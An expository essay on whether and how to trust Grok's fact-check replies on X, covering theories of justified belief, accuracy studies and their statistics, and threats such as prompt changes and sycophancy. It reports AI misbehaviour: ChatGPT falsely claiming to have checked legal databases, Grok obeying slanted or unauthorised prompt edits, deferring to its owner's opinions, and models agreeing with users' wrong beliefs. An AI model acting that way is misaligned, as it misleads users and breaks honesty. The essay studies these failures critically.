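The success rate of a process can depend on how the process is described. The resident's belief comes from reading the output of an AI system. It also comes from reading Grok's replies on X, Grok's replies about crime statistics, and an unsourced Grok reply about crime statistics. These descriptions are all correct, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the generality problem. Some invented figures for 1,000 checked replies show how much the success rate can vary with the description.

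| Description of the process | Replies checked | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing Grok's fact-checks | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| Believing its fact-checks on crime statistics | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Believing those on crime statistics that link to official figures | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Believing those on crime statistics that give no source | 40 | 16 | 40% |

If the resident's reply has no source, it belongs in every row except the one for replies with links. A reliabilist who requires 80% reliability would say that her belief is justified under the broadest description but not under the narrower ones. "AI" would be broader still, and would group Grok with systems that work quite differently.

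Narrowing the description as far as possible doesn't help. Only one reply fits "Grok's answer to this user about this post this morning", so the success rate for that description is either 100% or 0%. The process would count as perfectly reliable whenever the resulting belief was true, so the resident would already need to know whether crime had doubled to tell whether her belief came from a reliable process.

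A sensible choice for her is the narrowest class of replies that she can recognise and that somebody has checked often enough. She can see whether a reply has a link, but often can't see whether a search ran, so a success rate for "replies written after a search" would be little use to her. Small classes also give unreliable rates. If checkers had scored only 12 replies about crime and found nine correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The 850 correct replies out of 1,000 would give a much more precise rate, but for a mixture of topics. This rule gives her a rate to use, but it doesn't settle which process determines whether her belief is justified, and reliabilists still need to answer that.

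Magnus thinks an overall truth rate for chatbots would make no sense, because it would vary with the model, the date, the topic and the wording of the prompt. He is right about a figure for "AI", and even a figure for Grok may mislead. But rates for narrower classes may still be useful, just as insurers set prices for groups of drivers even though the drivers in each group differ.

### Reading the reply like an instrument

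People believe thermometers without expecting them to be sincere. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) describes three accounts of what a user needs to be justified in believing an instrument. Keith Lehrer requires her to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to defend its reading against objections. Ernest Sosa says that we need a rational basis for trusting instruments, though not for trusting our senses. A user can acquire that basis by relying on an instrument repeatedly and getting good results. Alan Millar stresses the ability to recognise what a reading indicates. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at half knows that the tank is half full, because the fuel level causes the needle to stand there.

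On these accounts, instruments get no default trust, which leaves the resident in much the same position as reductionism does. She also has much less evidence than someone reading Millar's gauge. The number of violent crimes in her city can affect Grok's reply only through police records, web pages, a search and the model's processing of the search results. If no search ran and the training text predates the figures, last year's crimes had no effect on the reply.

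Freiman doubts that theories of instruments suit chatbots, because those theories deal with signs such as lights and needles, not statements in a natural language. He argues that theories of testimony don't suit chatbots either, because they assume a speaker who has intentions, is responsible for what she says and can be an object of trust. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for cases in which a nonhuman source produces ordinary sentences. In his 2024 paper he calls such output "AI-testimony". Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, argues that an intermediate category is unnecessary and that AI can simply give testimony.

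For a reader deciding what to believe, the label for a belief matters less than the conditions that justify it. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) criticises Freiman for not saying when a technology-based belief is justified. Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the reader uses the output. A reader who takes it at face value treats the source as a testifier, while one who interprets it treats the source as an instrument. For example, Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, so when it shows 1:55, he believes it is about 1:45. The clock is never right, but its error is stable and he knows how to read it. His conditions for justification are that the instrument's output varies with the world in a stable way, that the user has good grounds to believe this, and that she has a reliable method for getting from the output to a belief.

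The resident could read Grok this way if she knew its tendencies. Suppose that in early January, before the police publish anything, the bot tends to rate claims about the previous year's crime "false". A reader who had noticed this could take "false" to mean "no published figures support this yet", and she would often be right. This would be harder if the bot's tendencies changed every few weeks, just as Iizuka could not use a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

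He also models a reader who takes replies at face value but believes only some of them. Let *a* be the chance that a reply is true, and *b* the chance that the reader judges correctly whether it is true. She believes a true reply with probability *b* and a false one with probability 1 − *b*. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a reply she believes is true equals

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

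Suppose a bot is right 60% of the time, and a reader correctly judges 90% of its true replies and 90% of its false ones. She ignores 42% of the replies, and about 93% of those she accepts are true (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04)). If she accepted every reply, only 60% would be true.

The result depends heavily on *b*. If she judges correctly 60% of the time, the figure falls to about 69%. If she is only guessing, at 50%, it is 60%, the same as believing every reply. For a partisan who judges wrongly 60% of the time on a heated topic, it would be 50%. The resident asked Grok because she couldn't tell whether crime had doubled, so she would probably judge correctly only about half the time on this question. The model also assumes that the reader's mistakes are independent of the bot's, which is doubtful if both tend to go wrong on claims that merely sound plausible. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues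 warn in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that fluent conversation and hidden workings make it hard for users to match their trust to how trustworthy a chatbot is.

### Five ways to size up a source, with and without links

Magnus concludes that the ordinary ways people judge unfamiliar sources mostly fail for chatbots. He was writing mainly about the ChatGPT of 2023, which answered from its training text. Grok can search the web and sometimes gives links, so his argument needs testing against a reply that includes a link.

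People often believe a claim because an established authority made it. Magnus says that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models what people write but has no independent connection to what they write about. He cites two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it couldn't do. A link partly solves this problem. If Grok links to the police department's table, the department is the authority, and the bot only has to find the table. But the department's authority doesn't automatically extend to the bot's sentence above the link, as the Campact reply showed.

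Style is another guide to whether a writer is reliable, since someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Magnus argues that this correlation fails for language models, because training teaches them to write like experts whether or not the content is right. Links make this slightly worse by making a reply look more scholarly to readers who don't open them.

A reader can also use plausibility to rule out absurd answers. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which a reader can reject without knowing any philosophy. But he thinks plausibility gives little reason to accept an answer, because the chatbot may have stated a guess as an assertion. Even rejecting answers that seem absurd is risky when the claim is disputed. A resident who is sure that her city is falling apart may find a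 fact-check absurd when it correctly rates that claim false.

The fourth method is to question the source about things you already know and, if it does well, trust it a little beyond them. This makes sense with a person, because it would be a coincidence if his knowledge ended exactly where yours did. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about scientific risk well and then get the closely related thesis with the three names badly wrong, which only a handful of papers discuss. The resident might find that Grok knows the national crime rate and wrongly conclude that it knows her city's. With a link, she can check the claim she is asking about instead of extrapolating.

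Finally, people compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that anyone who will also consult traditional sources may as well skip the chatbot. The second point is weak when the chatbot searches the web. Finding the right table on a police website can take longer than reading it, so a chatbot that finds the table in a minute is useful even if its verdict is wrong.

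A link overcomes much of Magnus's argument only if the reader opens it. The argument still applies to most of Grok's replies, which give no identifiable source. Magnus does not claim to have proved that nobody can ever trust a chatbot. He asks for a reason that the user can clearly explain. Evidence that similar replies were right nine times out of ten when people checked would be such a reason, but none of his five methods can supply it from the reply alone.

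The theories differ most when a reply cites no source. The table applies them to the resident's "false" verdict and includes the assurance account for comparison.

| Theory | What the resident needs | What to do with an unsourced "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Evidence that this bot is usually right about claims like this | Withhold belief until she has the evidence, or look up the police figures |
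| Anti-reductionism | No undefeated reason for doubt | Start by believing it only if the default covers bots; look for evidence once she learns of the warning or past errors |
| Process reliabilism | A process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not she knows it | Believe it if replies of the relevant kind are mostly right, which she can't tell from this reply |
| Lackey's hybrid view, if it extends to bots | A reliable statement and some modest reasons of her own | Believe it only if she has some sign that the bot handles crime figures well |
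| Instrument reading | A stable output, grounds for thinking it stable, and a reliable way to interpret it | Treat it as a reading, and correct for any habits of the bot that she knows |
| Assurance account | A speaker who takes responsibility for the claim | Don't believe it on the bot's word; look for a person or institution that answers for the figures |

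## Estimate the source's accuracy from its record

The resident could judge the reply better if she knew how often replies like hers are right. Several teams have scored past answers from Grok or its rivals, and their results look inconsistent. On one test Grok was wrong 94% of the time, and on another a group of chatbots that included Grok was right about three-quarters of the time. Most of the difference comes from how each team chose its questions and what it counted as a mistake.

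### How to build a track record

A track record is a source's past answers, scored against some standard. Compiling one requires choosing the claims, deciding the correct answers, scoring the source's answers, and estimating how much luck could have affected the result.

The easiest claims to test an AI on are those in the archives of professional fact-checkers, which already include verdicts. But fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%, so a bot that called every claim untrue would score almost 99% against a typical archive. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true. On X, users also choose what to ask about, and Grok's own verdicts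 there split almost evenly between true and false.

Community Notes have a similar problem as a standard for judging a bot's accuracy. X never displays a note saying that a post is accurate, so displayed notes can show how often a bot approves a misleading post but not how often it rejects a true one. Community Notes also cover few of the posts that users ask about. Bobek and colleagues found them for only 7,745 of the 69,157 posts on which users had called Grok.

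A random sample of the posts that users ask about is better, but then somebody has to work out the right answers. The reference standard, against which a team scores the bot, is usually a professional fact-checker's rating, which can also be wrong. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, reported that Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, appeared to be wrong in writing that physics is traditionally the first award at the Nobel Prize ceremony. Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, disputes this and calls the supposed error a hallucination "that wasn't". If he is right, anyone scoring against PolitiFact would have marked a correct sentence as an error.

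Marking the answers also takes judgement. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and the two agreed on 84. When both read a reply as plainly true or false, they agreed 99% of the time, so nearly all their disagreements were over whether a hedged reply counted as mixed.

A chatbot's failure rate may include questions it declined to answer. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, tested chatbots for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese bots often declined to respond. A refusal leaves a false claim uncorrected but doesn't mislead the person asking. If a bot declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 13 of the rest wrong, its failure rate is 53%, but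 only 13 of its 60 answers (22%) are wrong. The resident already has a verdict, so she needs the error rate among answers given.

Other studies measure the share of answers that contain an error. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For Grok it was nearly 52%. In an earlier study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists found a factual inaccuracy in 20% of more than 3,000 answers and a significant problem of some kind in 45%, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025).

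These rates are a poor measure of how often a verdict is wrong, because an answer can reach the right conclusion and still get a date wrong. Long answers also have more chances to include an error. If a typical answer makes eight factual statements and the errors are independent, a 52% chance of at least one error means that each statement is right about 91.2% of the time (0.912^8 ≈ 0.48). That per-statement accuracy matters to a reader who wants to repeat one detail from a reply, but the resident mostly wants to know whether "false" is right.

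### Grok against hired fact-checkers

Renault's team studied the situation closest to hers. In the September 2026 version of their study, which Wack and Warren summarise, the team hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts that the bots had fact-checked on X. Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

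With only 188 posts, the 57.9% figure depends partly on which posts happened to be sampled. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.579 × 0.421 / 188), or about 0.036. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from roughly 51% to 65%. The formula treats each post as a single yes or no, but no whole number of posts out of 188 comes to 57.9%. The figure is presumably an average over several ratings per post, so the true interval may be a little narrower. Reducing the margin of error to three percentage points would take about 1,040 posts.

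The 1.4-point gap between the bot and the fact-checkers is far too small to establish a real difference on its own. Based on this study, the bot could agree with professionals noticeably less often than they agree with one another, or more often.

Such figures can easily change. In February 2026, an earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* reported on 100 posts. Grok's public bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. That version described both bots as significantly behind the professionals. In the larger sample, Grok's figure rose, the professionals' figure fell, and the 9.5-point gap between them almost disappeared.

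In the 100-post version, the researchers also tested versions of Grok through the API, the interface developers pay to use in their own software. Those versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The public bot may run with different instructions or a different model, or do less searching. Whatever the cause, studies that test Grok through the API may overstate the accuracy of the replies people see on X.

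### From agreement to accuracy

Grok's 57.9% agreement with fact-checkers doesn't directly measure how often it is right, because some of the disagreements will be the fact-checkers' mistakes. The fact-checkers disagree with one another on about four posts in ten, and when two of them give conflicting verdicts, at least one must be wrong.

Two simplifying assumptions make it possible to estimate the accuracy behind these figures. Suppose every verdict is either true or false, and everybody's errors are independent. Let *p* be the chance that a fact-checker is right. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

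*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.593,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.72. Now let *q* be the chance that the bot is right. It agrees with a fact-checker when both are right or both are wrong, so

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.579,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.68. On these assumptions Grok is right about 68% of the time, a good deal more often than it agrees with a professional.

The first equation has another solution, *p* ≈ 0.28, in which the fact-checkers and the bot are both usually wrong. The agreement figures don't rule this out. We reject it because we have other reasons to think professional fact-checkers are right more than half the time.

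The estimate is also less precise than the agreement rate. A one-point change in agreement moves *q* by about 2.3 points because the fact-checkers are so noisy. The interval of 51% to 65% for agreement therefore becomes roughly 52% to 85% for accuracy, and any uncertainty about *p* would widen it further.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The team's ratings evidently include verdicts between "true" and "false", since the 100-post version distinguishes ordinary disagreement from strong disagreement, where one rating is "true" and the other "false". With more than two possible verdicts, two people who are both wrong may still disagree, so the same agreement rate implies higher accuracy.

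Independence is harder to believe. Fact-checkers read the same agencies and newspapers, and a misleading source can catch several of them at once. The effect on the estimate depends heavily on whether the bot falls for the same source:

| Assumption | Each fact-checker is right | Grok is right |
|---|---|---|
| True or false only, independent errors | 72% | 68% |
| Three possible verdicts, independent errors, both wrong verdicts equally likely | 75% | 73% |
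| True or false only; on one post in ten, a bad source misleads the fact-checkers and Grok | 59% | 54% |
| True or false only; on one post in ten, a bad source misleads the fact-checkers but not Grok | 59% | 97% |

There is no good reason to believe the 97% figure, which comes from a small change to an assumption that no one has checked. All four rows fit the published agreement rates exactly, so those rates can't show which row is right.

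Some of the disagreement may not be error at all, since two fact-checkers could read a phrase like "violent crime doubled" in different ways.

A more accurate standard would narrow the range. If three fact-checkers are each right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right about 80% of the time. A scorer can score verdicts on some claims without relying on opinions. Once the police have published their annual table, anyone can check a verdict on the resident's post against it, as long as the post makes clear which crimes it means.

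### Fifteen models on old political claims

Much larger tests exist, but they use claims that professionals have already checked. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims from PolitiFact's archive, which runs from 2007 to October 2024, and reported results for 6,137 of them. Each model had to pick one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say it lacked enough information.

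DeVerna and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is not the percentage of right answers. For each of the six ratings, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct with the share of claims belonging under that rating that the model found. Macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores. A model gets no credit for answering "False" where PolitiFact said "Mostly False", so it can score low on this test and still do decently at telling true claims from false ones. They cite earlier work in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when it had two labels to choose from, but on only 10% of the claims rated "True" when it had six.

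The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 with no outside help. Versions that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models, adding 0.50 for GPT-4o, but made no difference to Google's, which rarely cited any page. The researchers also built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave every model the six most similar to each claim. GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.90 with nine summaries.

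DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information and can reason well enough once they have it. Their experiment favored that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the search found the matching article 98% of the time. A model could score well by copying the rating. Models also often looked up the answer with ordinary web search, since about 45% of the replies from OpenAI's search models linked to the PolitiFact article that held it.

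The high scores therefore apply to claims that a professional has already checked, and hardly anyone fact-checks a post about one city's crime rate. The low scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, which their makers have since replaced with much stronger ones. The finding about search will probably stay true longer, because a bot can't report last year's figures without a source.

### Propaganda and viral fakes

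NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of more recent systems that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, each with a fact-check. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, along the lines of "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, including Grok.

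NPR passed a chatbot's answer only if it opened by giving the right answer or challenging the premise, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Under this strict standard, the chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time on average. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta's chatbot presented the story as a French magazine's reporting and added in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR reasonably did not count that as a debunk, since many readers would never read that far.

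However, every story in the test was false, so a bot that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The result is some evidence of how often chatbots accept false stories, but the resident has a "false" verdict, which would mislead her if the claim were true. The test did not measure how often chatbots reject true stories.

Google objected that the questions were rare and not representative of normal use. That is a fair reason not to apply the three-quarters figure to everyday questions, but people who ask about a suspicious war story are asking this kind of question. NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines and counted the cases where the relevant links on the first page only repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Since people who don't ask a chatbot will usually search instead, that comparison may matter more to a reader than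 the chatbot's score.

Thirty questions per chatbot are too few to rank the chatbots. A bot that passes 23 of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 88%, and the two questions about each story are not really independent tests. An earlier NewsGuard audit has the same weakness. The Decoder gives its August 2025 rates of repeating false claims as 10% for Claude, 16.67% for Gemini and 46.67% for Perplexity. Every rate it lists is a whole number of thirtieths, so each bot probably answered 30 questions. Claude and Gemini would then differ by only two answers, while Claude and Perplexity would differ by eleven, which is hard to attribute to chance.

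Full Fact (2026), an independent British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them. Several models gave misinformation both times. This complicates DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion, because a correct article on the web helps only if the chatbot finds it and identifies it as relevant.

Full Fact's later benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, gives a more favourable picture of ordinary questions. Full Fact staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood on the sensitive topics. The mistakes were more often out-of-date figures, or rules for one part of the UK that a chatbot presented as applying everywhere. A scorer who marked answers only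 "true" or "false" would miss many of these mistakes.

### Which record applies to this reply

In practice, a reader can handle the generality problem by estimating accuracy from the narrowest class of replies that they can recognise and that somebody has checked often enough. The tests suggest which features to look for.

The most important part of an accuracy record is the task that was tested. DW reports that in a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, researchers gave AI search tools excerpts from articles and asked where they came from. Grok got 94% of the queries wrong. That is a good reason not to ask Grok for the origin of a quotation, but it is weak evidence about whether Grok can compare two crime figures.

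Language makes a smaller difference. In a July 2026 audit for NewsGuard, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez found that chatbots repeated the same pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the difference to the sources available in each language.

An AI's accuracy on breaking news needs a separate score because a search in the first hours after an event finds mostly guesses. DeVerna and colleagues did not test new claims and warn that performance on them may be worse.

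DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, has the most detailed evidence. During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv drew over 6.8 million views, and Grok replied to questions about it 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Afterwards, Grok began citing the note and became more accurate.

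All 312 replies concern one video, so it would be a mistake to treat them as 312 independent tests. A rate near 31% from 312 independent claims would have a margin of error of about five points, but the bot might have misjudged a different video every time or never. DFRLab also looked at this video because it was a conspicuous case. Its larger figure of about 130,000 Grok posts on the war counts posts by subject, and nobody scored them for accuracy.

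Early answers are also hard to score. When a post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel, DFRLab found that Grok consistently said it could not verify this, in more than 170 replies. That was the right answer at the time. Counting every non-answer as a failure would mark all of those replies wrong, while waiting for the facts to come out would reward lucky guesses. For breaking news, the fairest test is whether the answer matched the evidence available that day.

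Pictures and videos also need a separate score because a bot has to check them differently. It can check a sentence by looking for other sentences on the same subject, but to check a video it has to work out where and when someone filmed or generated the footage, and accurate news on the subject can mislead it. In another of DFRLab's cases, Grok relied on real reports from outlets such as CBS News and CNN and judged fake footage of collapsing buildings to be authentic.

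AI fact-checks can also reject genuine material. After a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026, Grok told users that genuine footage of it came from Tel Aviv and insisted that a real photograph was AI-made, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes at least ten misleading clips whose problems Google's image-search summaries missed. Neither article gives a failure rate, since Full Fact started from misleading material. But together they show errors in both directions, so a reader can't correct for them by always leaning towards "fake".

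A bot's overall score can hide poor accuracy on one kind of question. In Wack and Warren's sample, only about 5% of the answered questions were about whether an image or video was authentic, so a bot could get most of those wrong with little effect on its overall score.

The crime post is an easier case because it makes a claim in words and, if the resident asks in summer, the official figures are already out. But none of these studies gives an accuracy rate for Grok on local crime. The nearest record is the 188 mixed posts, with an estimated accuracy of 68% and a range from barely better than chance to about 85%.

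If somebody has checked a few replies on crime statistics, she can improve her estimate by combining that record with the general one. Suppose she counts the general record as 20 checked replies, of which 68%, or 13.6, were right. If 9 of 12 replies about crime were right, her estimate is (13.6 + 9) / (20 + 12), or about 71%. If only 3 of the 12 were right, it drops to 52%. The weight of 20 is her judgement of how closely crime resembles the other topics people ask Grok about, and someone who doubts the resemblance might use 5. With 12 checks, that choice matters a lot when the two records conflict, but with 75 right out of 100, the estimate is 74% with a weight of 20 and 75% with a weight of 5.

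## Check whether the record still applies to this answer

The best accuracy record the resident has for Grok covers replies by Grok-3. The reply under the crime post probably comes from a later model with different instructions. The subject may matter to the bot's owner, her wording may have biased the answer, and the search may have turned up planted material. Any of these can make even a good record a poor guide to this reply.

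### Changes that nobody announces

A company can change a bot's answers without changing the model by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt for Grok's account on X. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation without any proof, in replies to people who had asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) mentions a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, and DW mentions a user who asked about HBO. When another user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily.

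xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. In the statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, the company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. It reversed the edit and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Readers could easily see that something was wrong with those replies, but an edit to Grok's prompt in February 2025 was much harder to spot. techyes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’* reports that, for a time, the prompt instructed Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. A reply written under that instruction would have looked ordinary,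 with a few sources missing. Users caught the edit because they noticed the instruction itself.

Instructions can also shift many answers at once. By early July 2025 Grok's prompt included an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) connects this instruction with users' complaints about Grok's politics. The New York Times then put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly those on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025). The test shows that a record from May could be out of date by July even if the bot's name stayed the same, though it can't show that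 Grok became less accurate, because the questions were about ideology.

A reader could try to check the published prompts for changes. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts, including the one for the bot on X, when OpenAI, Google and Meta released none for their main systems. But in September 2026 xAI's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, still listed the prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025, while other projects on the page were current. It seems much more likely that xAI had stopped publishing the changes than that the prompts had stayed the same for almost ten months.

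The published files were incomplete even in 2025. After Grok posted antisemitic replies that July, xAI's explanation included an instruction that Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, could not find in the published history.

The name "Grok" may stop referring to a single system. In October 2026 Musk said that Grok Bot, an app that carries out tasks for users, would use whichever company's model suited the job, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, notes that Musk didn't explain which model would do which tasks. The announcement didn't cover the account that answers "is this true?" on X, but if that account ever worked the same way, one accuracy figure for "Grok" would average over several companies' models.

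The resident can at least compare the date of a record with the date of her reply. She can also ask the bot again about a few claims it has answered before and whose truth she knows. A changed answer would be a reason to doubt the old record, though unchanged answers would be little evidence of how well the bot checks claims about crime.

### Subjects the owner cares about

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. While he waited, it displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views". It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, saw the same behaviour on the first attempt, on 11 July. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), an Associated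 Press report in The Star, describes the behaviour as happening sometimes but not always.

Nothing in the prompt told Grok to look up Musk's opinion. Willison guessed that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, so it searched for the owner's opinion when a user asked for its own. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI also called the look-ups undesirable in a "truth-seeking AI" and was working on a fix to the model itself.

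This episode is weaker evidence about fact-checks than it seems, because Howard and Willison had asked for Grok's opinion. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. "Is this true?" is closer to the "one" question. Howard also found that less sensitive topics didn't trigger the look-ups. However, both men could see the searches, while someone reading a public reply on X usually sees no sources.

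Grok also contradicts its owner. In June 2025 it said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support, and Musk stepped in after a user complained. Mantzarlis found in March 2026 that it still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies* (Unger, 2026), an opinion piece, accuses Musk of using X to help Republicans win elections. It also accuses Grok of promoting Russian deepfakes of a Democratic Senate candidate, but reports that Grok recognised them as fake. These cases show that Grok doesn't simply repeat Musk's views. They are weaker evidence about how it will answer next month, because some of the prompt changes in the New York Times analysis came directly after Musk himself complained.

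An operator also chooses what a model learns from, and readers can't see that choice in a reply. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) staged political debates between simulated users and four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. The team then trained models further on matched sets of 52,304 articles from either Wikipedia or xAI's Grokipedia, and found that the choice of political texts could largely erase the gap or reverse it. Accepting an argument isn't the same as getting a fact wrong, and the team did not test Grok. But the experiment makes it plausible that changing the training material could bias a fact-checker without any written instruction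 that someone could discover.

The subject of the claim is therefore the reader's best clue to whether the record still applies. A verdict about Musk, his companies or his political allies deserves more suspicion than one about a football score. Verdicts about crime fall somewhere in between, because crime is a partisan issue in the United States and Musk has strongly supported Trump.

### The way somebody put the question

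Language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which the statement "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

A user's stated belief sways a model most when the model has no firm answer of its own. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, put 12,165 yes/no questions to Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, with and without a sentence stating the user's wrong belief. When the models answered without reasoning first, DeepSeek had the largest share of right answers that turned wrong, at 12.1%. But with reasoning switched on, Qwen ended up giving the user's wrong answer to 56.1% of the questions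 on which it had been uncertain. Telling the models to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but didn't raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern in more advanced models, using moral judgements instead of facts. A fairly confident contrary opinion moved models about 40 points more on cases where their own answers were split than on cases they always answered the same way. Claude Opus 5 didn't move at all. A leading question could skew the answer most on a claim like the crime post in early January, before any figures exist.

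Neither team tested Grok. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) included it among 106 models, but the questions were about personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Stating a preference first ("I've settled on Luna") raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the models. When the question ended with "right?" instead, Grok 4.3 agreed 11 points more often than it did with a neutral question, while Grok 4.7 agreed 3 points less often. So a record of how one version responds to leading questions may not apply to the next.

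An AI may also fail to correct a falsehood that the question assumes. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, with 25 facts. The model left a false statement uncorrected in 18 of 25 cases when the question took it for granted, as in asking how many people live in "London, capital of France". It did so in only one of 25 cases when the question was leading. Minerva-7B is far weaker than Grok, so the rates won't transfer, but it is still safer to ask "Did violent crime double?" than "Why did violent crime double?"

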